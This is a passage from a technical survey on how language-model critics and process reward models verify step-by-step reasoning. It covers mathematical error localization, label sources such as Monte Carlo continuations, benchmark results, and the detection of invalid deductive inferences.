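Pandit and colleagues tested how reasoning length affects verification by running three models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on the task of labeling every step. From low to high effort, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms, which puts its low-effort score at about 76. Each model's weights are the same at every setting, so these gains come from the extra reasoning.

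But they are much smaller than the gaps between models. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B scores 61.5 on this task, against 24.7 for GPT-4.1 and 18.4 for Llama-3.3-70B. Either reasoning training improves checking even when the model writes little, or other differences between the models explain the gaps. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every version of gpt-oss-120B in it has had reasoning training.

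Another comparison switches long reasoning on and off. On the logs of tool-using agents in *AgentProcessBench*, Qwen3-8B labeled steps correctly 6.1 points more often with reasoning on, and found the first error 5.3 points more often. Both modes use the same weights, so this comparison does not test reasoning training, though it is sometimes read that way. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that switching reasoning off inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The smaller Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes from larger models that had already had reasoning training. With reasoning off, the model therefore still has whatever that training changed in its weights.

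That may help explain a result from Zhou and colleagues. With reasoning off and a standard prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a previous-generation model nine times its size, averaged 59.7. Newer training data could also explain the gap.

The comparison closest to the question is between two models trained from the same base model in different ways. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such pairs in *DeepCritic*. One model in each pair is the ordinary instruction-following version. DeepSeek made the other by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its R1 model, a process called distillation. The rates in the table are for the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. The average covers six test sets: the four parts of ProcessBench, a PRM800K test set and a set of grade-school solutions.

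| Critic | Acceptance rate, Omni-MATH | Localization rate, Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.5% | 20.9% | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.4% | 40.6% | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 88.0% | 5.5% | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.5% | 33.9% | 63.4 |

Both models' average scores roughly tripled after distillation, and both beat GPT-4o, which scored 58.2. Before distillation, the instruction-following Llama model rejected most valid solutions, while the Qwen model accepted most flawed ones. Afterward, both accepted about three quarters of valid solutions and located at least a third of the errors.

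The gain is probably somewhat inflated. The versions differ in all of their later training, not just the reasoning training, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct specializes in solving problems, so it may handle an unfamiliar instruction badly. The distilled Qwen model is still 29 points ahead of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 34.1. I think this large gap is a more sensible estimate for models of this size. None of the distilled models' training described here targets checking other people's solutions, so the ability seems to carry over from solving problems.

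### Critics trained for the task

Yang and colleagues also trained a critic directly, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had noticed general models tend to follow the logic of a step instead of challenging it, so before training they built examples of more careful checking.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critiqued each step separately in a sample of human-labeled PRM800K solutions. It then wrote a second critique, in which it either checked the step by another method or looked for flaws in the first critique. The researchers kept only solutions for which the second round matched the human label on every step. In these solutions, the first critiques had missed about 14% of the incorrect steps, all of which the second critiques caught. The larger model merged each pair of critiques into one text that reads as a single train of thought, including the doubts.

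Fine-tuning on about 4,500 of these long critiques raised the average balanced F1 from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning on 40,700 human-labeled examples from PRM800K then raised it to 67.1. The reward was 1 for a correct final verdict and 0 otherwise.

A second version replaced the human labels with 14,200 automatic ones. For each solution with a wrong answer, the researchers cut the solution off after each step and had a model finish it many times. They labeled a step as the first error if every attempt failed from that step and from all later steps, while more than half succeeded from each earlier step. This version scored 63.5, so most of the benefit did not need human labels at the second stage. The human labels helped most on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which overlaps with PRM800K.

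The automatic version of DeepCritic does no better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 63.4 without any training as a critic. Much of what DeepCritic learned may therefore be the general skill of reasoning at length. The best version beats the distilled model by 3.7 points, but by only 0.6 when each takes a majority vote over eight runs.

DeepCritic does have the practical advantage of criticizing the solution without solving the problem. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised its answers to 500 competition problems using DeepCritic's comments, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. Comments from the untrained 7B model lowered it to 76.2%. The distilled model's comments raised accuracy slightly more than DeepCritic's, but the model often did not stop at the first error as instructed and worked out the answer itself.

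A critic can pick out the step labeled as wrong but give an incorrect reason, as the paper's main example shows. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers, starting with x. Step 2 writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y² and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper treats this step as the error. The untrained model repeated the conclusion and accepted it. DeepCritic set y = 2k, derived x = k² − 3, and rejected the step because y only has to be even. But x is even, so k must be odd, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4.

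But x is even, so k must be odd, and then 2k − 2 and 2k + 2 are both multiples of 4. The conclusion is true, though the step doesn't justify it properly. DeepCritic reached the expected verdict with a faulty argument, and a reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't discourage this.

Training can also improve a model that already reasons. FARE-20B is gpt-oss-20B fine-tuned on 2.5 million evaluation examples. Zhou and colleagues measured its balanced F1 for localization on Hard2Verify at 41.5, against 31.4 for gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort. Adjusting FARE-20B's activations to make it stricter or more lenient, depending on the solution, raised the score to 51.1. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, however, the original gpt-oss-20B scored 45.3 at high effort. The prompts differed, but longer reasoning may improve the score about as much as the fine-tuning did, though it requires more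 computation per check.

Trained critics also become outdated quickly. Zhou and colleagues point out that new general models keep outperforming specialized ones built on older models, which weakens the case for an expensive training run.

### Newer models

Later tests use other protocols, so their results can't be added directly to the Hard2Verify table. In the closest test, reported in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini the Hard2Verify prompt for labeling every step. They ran it eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. The combined runs found around 90% of the incorrect steps, compared with 78.7% for a single run of GPT-5. This doesn't show that the newer model is better, because combining runs can only add flags, including false ones.

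Progress is clearer on a test that uses the same proofs at each level but requires more detailed answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 benchmark, first requires a model to say whether a proof is correct. At the second level, the model must also justify a verdict of "correct" by explaining what each step does, and at the third it must explain where and how an incorrect proof fails.

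| Critic | Verdict only | With an account of correct proofs | Also explaining the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% | 52% | 24% |

Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months after Claude Opus 4, scores almost three times as high on the strictest level. Yet a model can score near-perfectly on the verdict alone and still be unable to fully support it in many cases.

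Over-acceptance persists on harder proofs. On one subset of university-level proofs, Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5% of the sound proofs but correctly identified the fault in only 47.2% of the flawed ones. On a small set of research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues report that one run of GPT-5.5 at high effort found 54% of the errors expert referees had identified.

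### Where reasoning training helped little

Reasoning training does not guarantee a good critic. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 26.8 for localization on Hard2Verify, below Kimi K2, which has no reasoning training, and below the smaller Qwen3-14B (37.3) and Qwen3-8B (34.3). When Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a basic prompt, it accepted 94.0% of the valid solutions but located only 12.8% of the errors, the same pattern as in models without reasoning training.

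Some reasoning-trained critics make the opposite mistake and reject valid solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 52.4% of the valid solutions in Hard2Verify when asked for the first error. QwQ accepted 54.6% of the valid solutions in the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 92.6%. A model that keeps looking for faults has more chances to report a false one, although a strict prompt or an unfinished run could produce the same numbers.

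Early reasoning-trained critics also had trouble with solutions that came from long reasoning. *RedStar* (2025) describes an attempt to clean training data with first-error detection. The researchers condensed long chains into short solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and used votes from a critic to remove solutions with a faulty step. The filter did not bring the expected gains. Even o1-mini, which they considered the best critic available, struggled to find the errors in solutions to harder problems. In He and colleagues' test on long chains, the best critic was GPT-4-turbo, which has no reasoning training.

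More reasoning effort can add little once a model is already good at a task. *OSReward* (2026) tests models as judges of whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, a different job from checking a reasoning chain. On this test, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose only from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. It may also be possible to get the same gain with less computation. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that high effort made open models more accurate and consistent as proof checkers, but that combining several prompts without the extra reasoning mostly worked better.

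Even recent models have difficulty detecting omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* planted errors in reasoning chains about images and tested whether models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find them. Omitted steps were the hardest error type for every model. In a test that repeated each check five times, the contradictions were caught every time, but only 42.0% of the omissions were caught at least once. The errors that Seed-OSS-36B missed in Hard2Verify, an unproved generalization and a missing case, were also omissions. A critic cannot find such errors by recomputing the written steps, because it has to work out what the argument needed and notice that it is missing.

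## Models trained to score each step

A process reward model (PRM) usually scores steps without writing anything, so it takes far less compute per check than a critic does. The quality of its scores depends heavily on the step labels in its training data, and good labels are hard to get.

### From scores to a first error

Most PRMs start as ordinary language models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took models that solve mathematics problems and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that output one number. They read this number at the last token of each step, when the model has processed only the problem and the chain up to that point. Other PRMs keep the layer that predicts the next word. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), a step's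 score is the probability that the model gives to a special token meaning "no error".

Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of the earlier cosine solution 0.97, 0.91, 0.38 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step to score below it is step 2, which is correct. With a threshold of 0.3, the PRM flags step 3, and with 0.2 it accepts the whole solution. Researchers also combine the scores into a rating of the whole solution, usually by taking their product (here 0.07) or the lowest score (0.22). They use these ratings to pick the best of several solutions, and before ProcessBench they judged PRMs mainly by how well this worked.

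### Labels from people, continuations and other models

Human labels are the most direct source, but they are expensive. The 800,000 labels in PRM800K cover only about 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM*.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed an automatic substitute, now known as Monte Carlo labeling. It needs only problems with known final answers. A language model continues the solution N times from the end of step t, and k of the continuations reach the reference answer. The estimate for the step is

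MC(t) = k / N

The soft label for a step is the fraction of the N continuations sampled from that step that reach the correct final answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 if none does. Zhang and colleagues used N = 8 and discarded all steps after the first one labeled 0.

Step 2 of the cosine solution relies on a false identity. Suppose a model continues the solution eight times from there. In five continuations it goes back to cos 208°, subtracts 208° from 360°, and gives the right answer, 152. In the other three it continues from −28° and answers 28. The estimate is 5/8 = 0.625, so the hard label is 1 and the PRM is trained to score the false identity as a good step.

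A sound step can also be marked as incorrect when the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. If each continuation succeeds 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. An unsound step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has the same chance of a 0. The estimate depends only on how often the model succeeds from that point, which on hard problems is a poor guide to whether the step is right.

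A stricter rule, such as requiring six successes out of eight, would have caught the false identity. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the required number of successes from one towards eight, their PRMs got steadily worse at locating errors, probably because a stricter rule marks too many correct steps as wrong on hard problems. They conclude that training on Monte Carlo labels produces a value model, which predicts whether a solution will reach the correct answer, and that this is a different task from judging the current step.

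One refinement is to label each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If all eight continuations had succeeded before step 2, the drop to five would suggest a problem that 5/8 alone doesn't show. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on labels of this kind averaged 36.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, though both scores are low.

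Other refinements reduce the computation needed, sometimes by adding an assumption. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) runs continuations only for solutions with wrong answers, and marks every step of a solution with a right answer as correct. The math problems come from the MATH dataset, and in the MATH part of ProcessBench, experts found an error in 18.8% of the solutions with right answers. The share in Han and colleagues' data may be higher, because they chose the right-answer solutions that the model had been least certain about.

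The third source of labels is a language model that judges each step. It needs no reference answer and evaluates the step directly, but its mistakes carry over into the labels. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which misses or misplaces most of the errors in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use labels from the proof checker Lean, which avoid both kinds of guesswork but require a formal version of every step.

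### Which labels work best

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources by training four copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and testing them on ProcessBench. The first row shows the model trained on the data released with Math-Shepherd. The scores are balanced F1 for localization.

| Labels | Training solutions | Balanced F1, grade school | Acceptance rate, Omni-MATH | Localization rate, Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
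|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, older data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 54.4% | 12.1% | 40.1 |
| Language model, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 95.4% | 22.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 86.3% | 29.8% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores 13 points higher on grade-school problems, where a model can usually finish a sound solution. On Omni-MATH, it rejects almost half of the valid solutions and still misses or misplaces nearly 90% of errors. Both label failures would produce this result.

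Training on human labels gives the best average with the least data, even though all the labels are for MATH problems. Better labeling may not fully explain this lead, since PRM800K also has different problems and solutions. When Zhang and colleagues used the PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the Monte Carlo PRM beat the one trained on human labels, but only final answers were scored in that test.

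### Keeping only the labels that agree

Monte Carlo estimates and a language model's judgments go wrong for different reasons, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea in consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. In the cosine example, if a language model flagged step 2, its label would differ from the Monte Carlo label and the filter would drop the solution.

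The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for all 860,000. In a larger run, the filter cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, though there had been little difference before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels interfere with the PRM's training by giving many fully correct steps a value below 1.

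This recipe produced two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which averaged 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. Skywork-PRM-7B, the best open PRM in the original ProcessBench tests trained without human-labeled data from PRM800K, had scored 42.1. The 7B Qwen model also beat GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview, though o1-mini scored higher. The 72B model located 64.8% of the errors in Omni-MATH, compared with 36.6% for the model that had written its training labels.

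As with discarding disputed items from a benchmark, the filter probably removes many of the subtle errors, so the PRM never trains on them.

### The fall on harder solutions

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 in the tests that Pandit and colleagues ran on Hard2Verify. The last four columns of the table are for Hard2Verify.

| PRM | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | Balanced F1 | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Localization rate |
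|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 55.6% | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 44.4% | 81.7% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 17.6% | 95.9% | 5.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 7.5 | 11.8% | 93.2% | 5.5% |

These PRMs fail differently from the weak critics on the same test, which accepted nearly everything. The two Skywork models flag almost every solution, valid or not, and do no better than random guessing at finding the first error. The 72B model flags 78% of the flawed solutions, but in almost two thirds of those it picks the wrong step. It flags only about 10% of correct steps and 22% of incorrect ones, but a single flag is enough to reject a solution of nine or ten steps.

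The acceptance rates are rough estimates. The published percentages for the two Qwen models are all multiples of 1/18 for valid solutions and 1/82 for flawed ones, which suggests that Pandit and colleagues scored these PRMs on about half of the 200 solutions. If so, the 72B model accepted 10 of 18 valid solutions, and its true rate could be between about a third and three quarters. The localization rate is more certain, and it is low even allowing for the remaining uncertainty.

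Pandit and colleagues suggest that the PRMs' scores fell because PRMs learn whether a step could lead to a correct short answer, while most problems in Hard2Verify ask for a proof and have no short answer. The benchmark's stricter convention on unsupported claims probably matters too. Neither difficulty is specific to PRMs. The score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the critic that helped label their training data, fell even further. But gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning-trained critic, scored higher than the 72B PRM with less than a third of its parameters.

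### What planted errors can show

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on planted errors, because natural errors come in whatever mixture a model produces and can't easily show which kinds a PRM misses. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain specified kinds of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Two categories cover redundant or circular steps. Others include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, and statements altered so slightly that they still look true. The ninth has no errors and tests whether a verifier accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers checked 10% of the cases and approved over 92% of the modifications.

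The main score combines an F1 for correct steps with an F1 for incorrect steps, so random labeling scores about 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, about the same as o1-mini on a sample of the cases (68.8), while people scored 83.8. By category, the 72B PRM scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence, but only 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps. The score on redundant steps may be a poor measure of its ability, since most definitions of an error would not include a true but unnecessary step.

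PRMBench also found that some PRMs strongly tend to mark steps as correct. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accurately labeled 95.0% of correct steps but only 13.0% of incorrect ones.

Experimenters who plant errors know what they changed, so they can make controlled comparisons between error types. These tests don't measure how often a verifier will encounter each type in practice, or whether it will recognize errors that arise naturally. Pandit and colleagues object that errors planted by a model may differ from real ones, and that an edited solution may differ in style from one that a model wrote freely. A verifier could detect the edit from its style without understanding the mathematics.

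GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, 66.8 to 65.5, but almost 12 points lower on ProcessBench, which contains natural errors. The two benchmarks score different tasks, which could account for the reversal. GPT-4o also wrote the errors planted in PRMBench, and that may have helped it find them.

*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to reasoning about images. Its benchmark has 8,163 cases with nine error types, and even the strongest PRMs identified the errors with only about 30% accuracy. PRMs' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.86 with how much they improved performance on other tasks. Song and colleagues, however, had found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and success at picking the best of eight solutions. Whether a PRM's ability to detect planted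 errors predicts its usefulness therefore seems to depend on the benchmark and on how the PRM is used.

### PRMs that write before they score

A generative PRM writes a rationale for a step before labeling it, which makes it similar to a trained critic. (Some papers use the name more loosely, for any PRM that outputs its label as a word or token.) GenPRM (2025) is a well-known example. *PRO-Step* (2026) adapts GenPRM's design to questions that require looking up documents, where the PRM must also check each step against the retrieved passages.

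ScalePRM shows how to train a model to score each step without human labels or reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times, labeling each step. Rahman and colleagues then took a majority vote on each step. If 11 of the 16 checks rejected step 2 of a solution, for example, the consensus label for that step would be "incorrect".

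They randomly picked one of the 16 checks from those whose labels matched the consensus on every step, and used its text, including the rationales, as a training example. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these examples, and also trained a version on the labels alone. The table gives average balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training examples | Labels only | Rationales and labels |
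|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote over 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting helped both versions more than access to the reference answer did, though the margin was only about one point for the version trained on labels alone. Rahman and colleagues also labeled 788 steps by hand. The votes agreed with these labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The remaining disagreements are harder to remove by voting, because a vote can't correct a mistake the checking model makes most of the time.

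The version that writes rationales was worse at locating errors in all three rows. But it worked better as a reward for training a model to solve problems, with an average accuracy of 47.4% on six test sets, against 44.1% for the other version. Learning to imitate another model's explanations may therefore not be the best way to make a PRM reason.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) lets the PRM develop its own reasoning. The model thinks through a solution, labels every step, and then judges whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if this last judgment is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The idea is that checking the steps carefully leads to better judgments of the answer, so training reinforces the checking too.

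Training on only 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. This is higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, GenPRM-32B (77.6) and a prompted Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but lower than o1-mini. Part of the gain may come from fixing a mismatch with the prompt or output format, which could explain why the model scored lower on grade-school problems (52.1) than on the harder MATH problems (70.1) before training. The version without long reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When Fan and colleagues had that version output labels without reasoning first, training added only 0.7 points.

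They also give a theoretical argument for why the step labels improve:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

Here Z is the reasoning the model writes, Y the true step labels, D whether the final answer is right, and R what the model has worked out before it starts to write. The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the step labels. It must be large if the answer's correctness is uncertain before the model starts to write (the first term is large), the model's verdicts have a low error rate P (the second term is small), and the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right (the third term is small).

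The third condition weakens on hard problems. In each part of ProcessBench, half of the solutions have right answers, so there is initially one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Based on Zheng and colleagues' counts, knowing whether a chain is valid or flawed reduces this uncertainty to 0.11 bits for grade-school problems but only to 0.70 bits for Omni-MATH, where many flawed chains reach the right answer. Knowing which steps fail could reduce these figures somewhat. The inequality therefore guarantees much less on Omni-MATH, yet the trained model scores 80.0 there. The inequality also concerns the information in the reasoning, so it doesn't guarantee that the printed labels are accurate.

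The method depends on the model already tending to check steps. When Fan and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model kept getting better at judging the answer, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. A version of that model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. On logs of tool-using agents, where a task can fail without any single step being clearly wrong, the method improved finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.

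Since these PRMs explain their labels, people can also check the explanations. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read 60 outputs from the trained model that does not use long reasoning. The model correctly located the first error in 47 of them and also gave the right reason in 38 of those 47.

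## Detecting invalid inferences in deductive arguments written in words

A verifier can often check a step in a mathematical solution by redoing the calculation, but many deductive arguments in words have no calculation to redo. The verifier has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true.

An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all its premises are true. It is invalid if the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Here is an invalid argument about an orchestra:

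- All violinists here are members.
- Some members are paid.
- Therefore, some violinists are paid.

Suppose the orchestra has only two players, both members. Vera plays the violin and is unpaid, while Carl plays the cello and is paid. Both premises are true, but no violinist is paid. A situation with true premises and a false conclusion is called a countermodel.

In a real orchestra, some violinists may well be paid, which would make the conclusion true. The argument would still be invalid, because its premises don't rule out Vera and Carl's orchestra. A valid argument can also have a false conclusion. The argument "All violinists are members, and all members are paid, so all violinists are paid" is valid, but in Vera and Carl's orchestra its second premise and conclusion are false.

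A step is invalid if it has even one countermodel, a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. To prove a step valid, a checker has to rule out every countermodel. Logic programs do this by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and showing that the resulting statements can't all be true. Any step with contradictory premises passes this test, whatever its conclusion, because those premises can never all be true. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked human-written proofs this way and separately tested whether the premises of each step were consistent.

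Premises can prove a statement, refute it or leave it open. The premises about the orchestra leave open whether any violinist is paid. A verifier that labels statements only as true or false has no label for this third case.

### How a deductive step fails

The table shows five ways an inference can fail. The premises are that all violinists are members, some members are paid, every guest is a soloist or a conductor, all soloists are paid, Vera is a violinist, and Carl is a member.

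| Failure | Faulty step | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A premise that was never given | Vera is a violinist, so she is paid. | No premise says that violinists are paid. |
| A rule used in reverse | Carl is a member, so he is a violinist. | Members may play other instruments. |
| A quantifier error | Some members are paid, so Carl is paid. | The step treats "some" as "all". |
| A missed case | Every guest is a soloist or a conductor, and soloists are paid, so every guest is paid. | Conductors may be unpaid. |
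| A true conclusion that does not follow | Vera is a member, so she is a violinist. | She is a violinist, but her membership doesn't show it. |

The last step also uses a rule in reverse. It is harder to catch than the step about Carl, because a verifier that looks for the conclusion among the premises will find it there.

People make such errors too. In one proof that Ansari and Liza checked, a premise is that the song "As It Was" by Harry Styles is not both from the 12th century and classical music that Max listens to. The writer concluded that it is neither. This step is invalid because the premise only rules out both being true together, though anyone who knows the song will agree with the conclusion.

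*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in models' proofs into six types. Three are misreadings of the premises (misunderstanding a rule, ignoring a stated fact, inventing a fact) and three are errors in the inference itself (an invalid deduction, a rule applied to the wrong case, incomplete premises). A reversed rule appears in both groups, since the model may misread "if A, then B" as "if B, then A", or read it correctly and still argue from B to A. The written step can look the same either way, so counts of error types depend partly on the annotator's guess.

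In tests of single inferences, *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that most models had more trouble rejecting affirming the consequent than other fallacies. This fallacy reverses a rule, as in concluding that Dora is a violinist because all violinists are members and Dora is a member. The hardest valid form for these models was modus tollens, as in concluding that Dora is not a violinist because all violinists are members and she is not a member.

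### Artificial rule worlds and natural arguments

Researchers can get exact labels by generating the arguments from logic. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset in which a program builds each problem from a small artificial world. The world is written in first-order logic, a formal language with "all" and "some", and a program can turn a model's steps back into logic and check each one. The worlds can use invented categories, such as "gorpus", so that a model can't rely on remembered facts. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) corrupts chosen steps in PrOntoQA proofs, so every step has a known label.

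Even generated labels need checking. *JustLogic* (2025) is a benchmark of arguments written in words and built from seven argument forms. The researchers checked each of 7,000 problems by trying every combination of truth values. All 27,000 inferences in the proofs were valid, but the labels of 28 problems did not match the results of the check.

Such worlds leave out much of what makes natural arguments hard to judge. Their sentences come from templates, so few are ambiguous. The worlds also state every premise, while ordinary arguments rely on shared knowledge. If Marin eats four apples a day, most people would accept that he eats 120 in November, though no premise gives the length of the month. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example and allows a step to draw on such knowledge.

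Formal validity can also differ from what people accept. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) therefore labels each inference pattern separately for formal validity and for whether people accept it. In standard logics of obligation, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", which sounds absurd. Conversely, most people infer "you may have tea" from "you may have tea or coffee", but that step is invalid in standard formal systems. Verifying natural arguments therefore requires deciding which standard to apply.

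Ansari and Liza show that the labels are less exact when people write the proofs. They used P-FOLIO, a set of human-written proofs for FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday language. Each step comes with a list of the premises or earlier steps it relies on. They first had to drop 354 of 763 problems because the dataset's own logical version of the premises didn't support the official answer. A model then translated the steps of the remaining proofs into logic, and a solver checked 1,305 of them and found that 230 did not follow from the premises cited.

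Of those 230 steps, 191 followed from the full set of original premises. For example, one step concludes that a German politician sat in two parliaments, citing the premise that Heinrich Schmidt did so but not the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to the dataset's annotations. So the number of faulty steps depends heavily on whether a step must follow from what it cites or from everything given.

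### Checking a step from its cited premises alone

Ling and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, then OpenAI's main chat model, to check reasoning chains step by step. Their format, Natural Program, numbers the facts in the question, then numbers each step and lists the earlier statements it uses. They suspected that irrelevant statements distracted the model, so they showed it only the step being checked and the statements that step cites. The model reasons briefly and answers yes or no. The chain passes if every step does.

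The test used four sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, a set of date questions, and a task called Last Letters, which asks for the last letters of several words. Each set had 50 valid and 50 flawed examples labeled by people. The table shows averages across the six sets.

| What the model checked | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once, two worked examples | 97% | 7% |
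| Each step with all earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% |
| Each step with cited premises only, no worked example | 75% | 31% |
| Each step with cited premises only, one worked example | 85% | 54% |

By the usual formula, balanced F1 for detection rises from 13% in the first row to 66% in the last. Those two rows also differ in the format of the chains, so the middle rows are more informative. Removing the uncited statements improved both rates, but the worked example also mattered. The method didn't help on Last Letters, where it still rejected only 6% of flawed chains, perhaps because each step depends on all the earlier ones.

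There is good reason to check a step against only its cited premises. Adding premises can never make a valid inference invalid, so a step that follows from its cited premises also follows from everything given. But a step that follows from everything given will fail the check if its citation omits a premise it needs. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. A step correctly computes 0.46 inches for April but cites only the second fact. Their method rejects the step, and they count this as a success. However, they define a step's premises to include the question and all earlier steps, so the step is valid by their definition.

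Isolated checks also miss some misreadings. In another problem, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies and received more pennies from her parents. The chain correctly converts the quarters into 250 pennies, but the question is about the coins and doesn't require the conversion. The method doesn't flag this mistake.

A verifier can isolate a step too much. Some older methods compare a step with one earlier statement at a time, and *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) points out that they cannot detect errors that depend on several premises together. For example, "Vera is a member" follows from "all violinists are members" and "Vera is a violinist" together, but not from either one alone.

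*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that newer models often write an invalid step in a formal proof but reject the same inference when asked about it alone. Isolating the inference may not explain the difference, because writing a proof is a different task from checking one.

### Fallacy types in single steps

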